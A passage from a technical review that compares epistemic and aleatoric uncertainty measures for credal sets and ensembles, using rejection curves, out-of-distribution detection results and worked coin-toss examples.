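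| Total | S^* | 88.4 ± 10.3 | 73.0% | 9.3 | 90.6 ± 5.9 |
| Total | Total variation | 88.6 ± 10.2 | 73.2% | 0.001 | 91.0 ± 5.8 |

Each baseline does well on the part it defines directly and badly on the part it gets by subtraction. GH scores 87.1 as an epistemic measure, but its aleatoric remainder is the worst of the three aleatoric measures. Lower entropy ties for the best aleatoric score, but its epistemic remainder scores 7.6 points lower than GH. With the entropy difference, accuracy fell at more than half of the steps. A designer who doesn't need the two parts to add up to total uncertainty can use lower entropy for aleatoric uncertainty and GH for epistemic uncertainty.

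The standard deviations are large next to these gaps because they reflect variation between data sets, some of which are much harder than others. González-García and colleagues treat a measure as tied with the best if it is within one standard error, which is about 1.5 points for GH. By that rule, GH and total variation tie, and the entropy difference is well behind. A paired comparison would be more precise, because all the measures rank the same predictions on the same data.

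Total variation is barely more accurate than the better baseline for each part, but it is much faster for the epistemic part and the total. S^* − GH is the slowest measure because it needs both the solver for upper entropy and the sum over subsets. Lower entropy is the only baseline that is faster than its total-variation counterpart, which sometimes needs a solver for the upper end of its range.

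The evidence for more than ten classes is limited to five data sets and includes no results for GH, so it shows only that total variation beats the entropy difference by 5.3 points. The one-pass formula for GH would have been fast enough for four of the five data sets, which have 18 classes or fewer.

González-García and colleagues also tested a large image classifier on pictures of clothing and house numbers, this time building the credal sets from ten versions of the classifier. Each version had to give the training labels at least a set fraction, from 0.1 to 1, of the likelihood achieved by the best version. The subtracted parts tended to perform worse, as they had with random forests. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, total variation was competitive with the baselines for all three kinds of uncertainty.

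### The same predictions as a set and as a distribution

Comparisons between credal sets and second-order distributions usually involve different classifiers, so a better result may come from a better classifier. Wang and colleagues avoided this by building both from the same predictions. They represented each group of predictions both as a distribution that weights them equally and as a credal set defined by the lowest and highest probability of each class.

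The predictions came from six types of classifier: an ordinary ensemble of five networks, three kinds of four-member ensemble that need less computation, and two approximate Bayesian methods with ten sampled predictions. Wang and colleagues trained each one ten times per task. For the credal sets, they measured epistemic uncertainty with GH, MMI and the entropy difference. For the distributions, they used mutual information, the label-wise variance and a distance-based measure. The distance-based measure is the smallest possible sum of total variation distances from the networks' predictions to a single distribution. For networks A, B and C, B's prediction gives the smallest sum, 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

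The table gives percentages averaged over all six types of classifier. The first two columns are areas under accuracy-rejection curves, for CIFAR-10 and for tissue images from hospitals whose scanners supplied no training images. The other columns show how well the measures detect unfamiliar inputs, where 50% is chance. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 for the house-number and clothing columns, and on types of ship for the last column.

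| Measure | Rejection, CIFAR-10 | Rejection, new scanners | House numbers | Clothing | Corrupted ship images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 98.07 | 96.37 | 76.6 | 86.4 | 82.5 |
| Label-wise variance | 98.15 | 96.69 | 76.9 | 84.7 | 83.0 |
| Distance to one distribution | 98.23 | 96.83 | 81.7 | 87.3 | 85.1 |
| GH | 98.22 | 96.80 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 85.6 |
| Entropy difference | 97.64 | 96.13 | 78.0 | 87.4 | 79.3 |
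| MMI | 98.19 | 96.80 | 80.4 | 86.3 | 84.6 |

Whether credal sets or distributions perform better depends on which measures we compare. On house numbers, credal sets lead by about 6.5 points if we compare GH with mutual information, but distributions lead by about 3.8 points if we compare the distance-based measure with the entropy difference. A test of only one measure for each representation could therefore have favored either one.

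Wang and colleagues also counted statistically significant wins and losses for each type of classifier, giving each measure a net score between −30 and 30. The distance-based measure came first on all four rejection tests, with scores from 21 to 30, and GH came first on all four detection tests, with scores from 27 to 30. The entropy difference scored −28 or lower on every rejection test but came second on the clothing detection test, with 17.

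These scores show how consistent a difference is, not how large. On CIFAR-10, the distance-based measure led GH by only 0.01 points in area, yet their net scores were 28 and 20. The tissue task has two classes, so GH and MMI are equal, but their net scores among the credal measures are 10 and 2 for the new scanners. Rounding or a mistake in the table must account for this gap.

The measures differ much less in the rejection results than in the detection results. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the best and worst measures is 0.6 points for rejection and 6.5 points for detecting house numbers. Wang and colleagues point out that all the measures share the same predictions and high starting accuracy, and that different rankings often reject many of the same images. Detection depends more directly on how the scores change with new kinds of input.

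### Unfamiliar inputs and active learning

The entropy difference sometimes detects unfamiliar inputs better than mutual information does. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* trains 20 networks on CIFAR-10, varying how much each one's training focuses on the examples with the highest loss. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, the entropy difference scored 92.5% and mutual information 91.6%. With ordinary training, the scores were 91.6% and 90.6%. Wang and colleagues also found that the entropy difference beat mutual information on both CIFAR-10 tests, but it lost on both ship tests.

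The choice of credal set can matter as much as the choice of measure. With five networks and clothing as the unfamiliar input, the entropy difference scored 95.1% with the set defined by class ranges and 94.1% with the smaller set of the networks' mixtures. The larger set raised the uncertainty scores of unfamiliar images more than those of familiar ones. With 20 networks, its advantage shrank to 0.4 points.

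Noise in the labels also weakened detection. With five networks trained by the new method and the same test images, the detection score for house numbers fell from 96.6% to 92.2% when 10% of the training labels were randomised, and to 88.9% at 20%. Some loss is expected because the networks learn less from noisy labels, but the experiment can't distinguish this from label randomness affecting the epistemic score.

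A measure can score well at out-of-distribution detection without isolating epistemic uncertainty. Few CIFAR-10 images are ambiguous, so a measure of total uncertainty could also separate them from images of house numbers. A harder test would include many familiar but ambiguous images, which should have high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty.

The evidence on active learning comes from experiments with second-order distributions. Mutual information did better than total entropy in the experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues, and the zero-one epistemic measure did best in those by Hofman and colleagues. None of the comparisons of credal measures discussed here tests active learning, though Wang and colleagues leave it to future work. This gap is unfortunate because the earlier coin example suggests that using GH would lead to labelling very different cases than using the entropy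 difference.

### What a rejection curve rewards

Coins also show why a good rejection curve is weak evidence for an epistemic measure. Suppose a learner has tossed three coins ten times each and seen five, seven and nine heads, matching the coins' true chances of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The imprecise Dirichlet model from the section on upper and lower entropy gives three equally wide intervals for the chance of heads. The learner can bet on heads for each coin, but may decline the bets it is least sure of.

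| Measure | Fair coin | Coin with chance 0.7 | Coin with chance 0.9 | Accuracy after declining 0, 1 and 2 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 70%, 70%, 70% |
| S^* − S_* | 0.020 | 0.169 | 0.397 | 70%, 60%, 50% |
| S_* | 0.980 | 0.811 | 0.414 | 70%, 80%, 90% |
| S^* | 1 | 0.980 | 0.811 | 70%, 80%, 90% |

The learner has the same amount of data on each coin, so it can reasonably give all three the same epistemic uncertainty. GH gives them equal scores, and its curve is flat on average because the learner can only break the ties at random. Lower entropy, which measures guaranteed randomness, has a perfect curve. Adding some lower entropy to GH would improve the curve but make the score a worse measure of epistemic uncertainty.

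The KEEL results show the same effect. Lower entropy has an area of 89.2, while the epistemic measures in the table reach at most 87.1. Lower entropy is not an epistemic measure, so a larger area does not necessarily mean that a score captures ignorance better.

GH nevertheless does far better on real data than on the coins. One likely reason is that an ensemble's average prediction limits how much its members can disagree. If ten networks give melanoma an average probability of 0.02, none of them can give it more than 0.2, so GH for two classes is at most 0.2 bits. At an average of 0.5, it can reach 1 bit. GH therefore tends to be higher where the diagnosis is in doubt, so it can predict errors that come from randomness as well as from ignorance.

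These rejection tests also leave out a simple baseline, one minus the highest probability in the average prediction. It needs no credal set, and under the zero-one loss it is the ensemble's estimate of its error rate. The tests therefore rank the credal measures against one another but don't show that any of them is better than this baseline for deciding when to abstain.

Two corrections improve how the curve is summarised, but neither distinguishes errors due to ignorance from errors due to randomness. González-García and colleagues count the steps at which the curve does not fall, because two curves with the same area can have different shapes. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* divides the gain in accuracy by the largest possible gain, so a classifier that improves from 60% to 80% and one that improves from 90% to 95% both score 0.5. This removes the advantage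 of starting from a higher accuracy.

### Repeated labels and known probabilities

When several experts label each image, evaluators can compare an aleatoric score with the split of the experts' votes instead of with a single diagnosis. They can also test the proposal to report aleatoric uncertainty as an interval by checking whether the entropy of the votes lies between S_* and S^*.

Each lesion needs votes from many experts, because entropy computed from only a few votes is too low on average. If a lesion is equally likely to receive either of two labels, its entropy is 1 bit. But two independent experts would agree half the time, so the entropy of their votes would average only 0.5 bits. With ten experts, the average is 0.92 bits. Votes also measure disagreement among experts, who may all give a lesion the same wrong label when a biopsy would show the correct one.

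Evaluators can test epistemic measures more directly on artificial data with known probabilities. They can add training cases without changing the randomness, then check whether the epistemic score falls while the aleatoric score stays near its true value. Wimmer and colleagues used a similar design with real images, but they did not know the true randomness of those images. Hüllermeier and colleagues include a simple case of this design, with simulated coins, in their supplement.

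Known probabilities also make it possible to check whether the credal set contains the true probability, which a rejection curve cannot show. For a fair coin and the same model with two imaginary tosses, the interval after ten tosses contains 0.5 if between four and six land heads, which happens 66% of the time. After 100 tosses, the interval is much narrower and contains 0.5 only if between 49 and 51 land heads, which happens 24% of the time. GH has fallen from 0.167 to 0.020 bits. The learner's estimate has improved, but its credal set now excludes the true probability about three times in four, usually by a small margin. When it does, S^* is below the coin's true entropy of 1 bit, so it is no longer an upper bound on the randomness.
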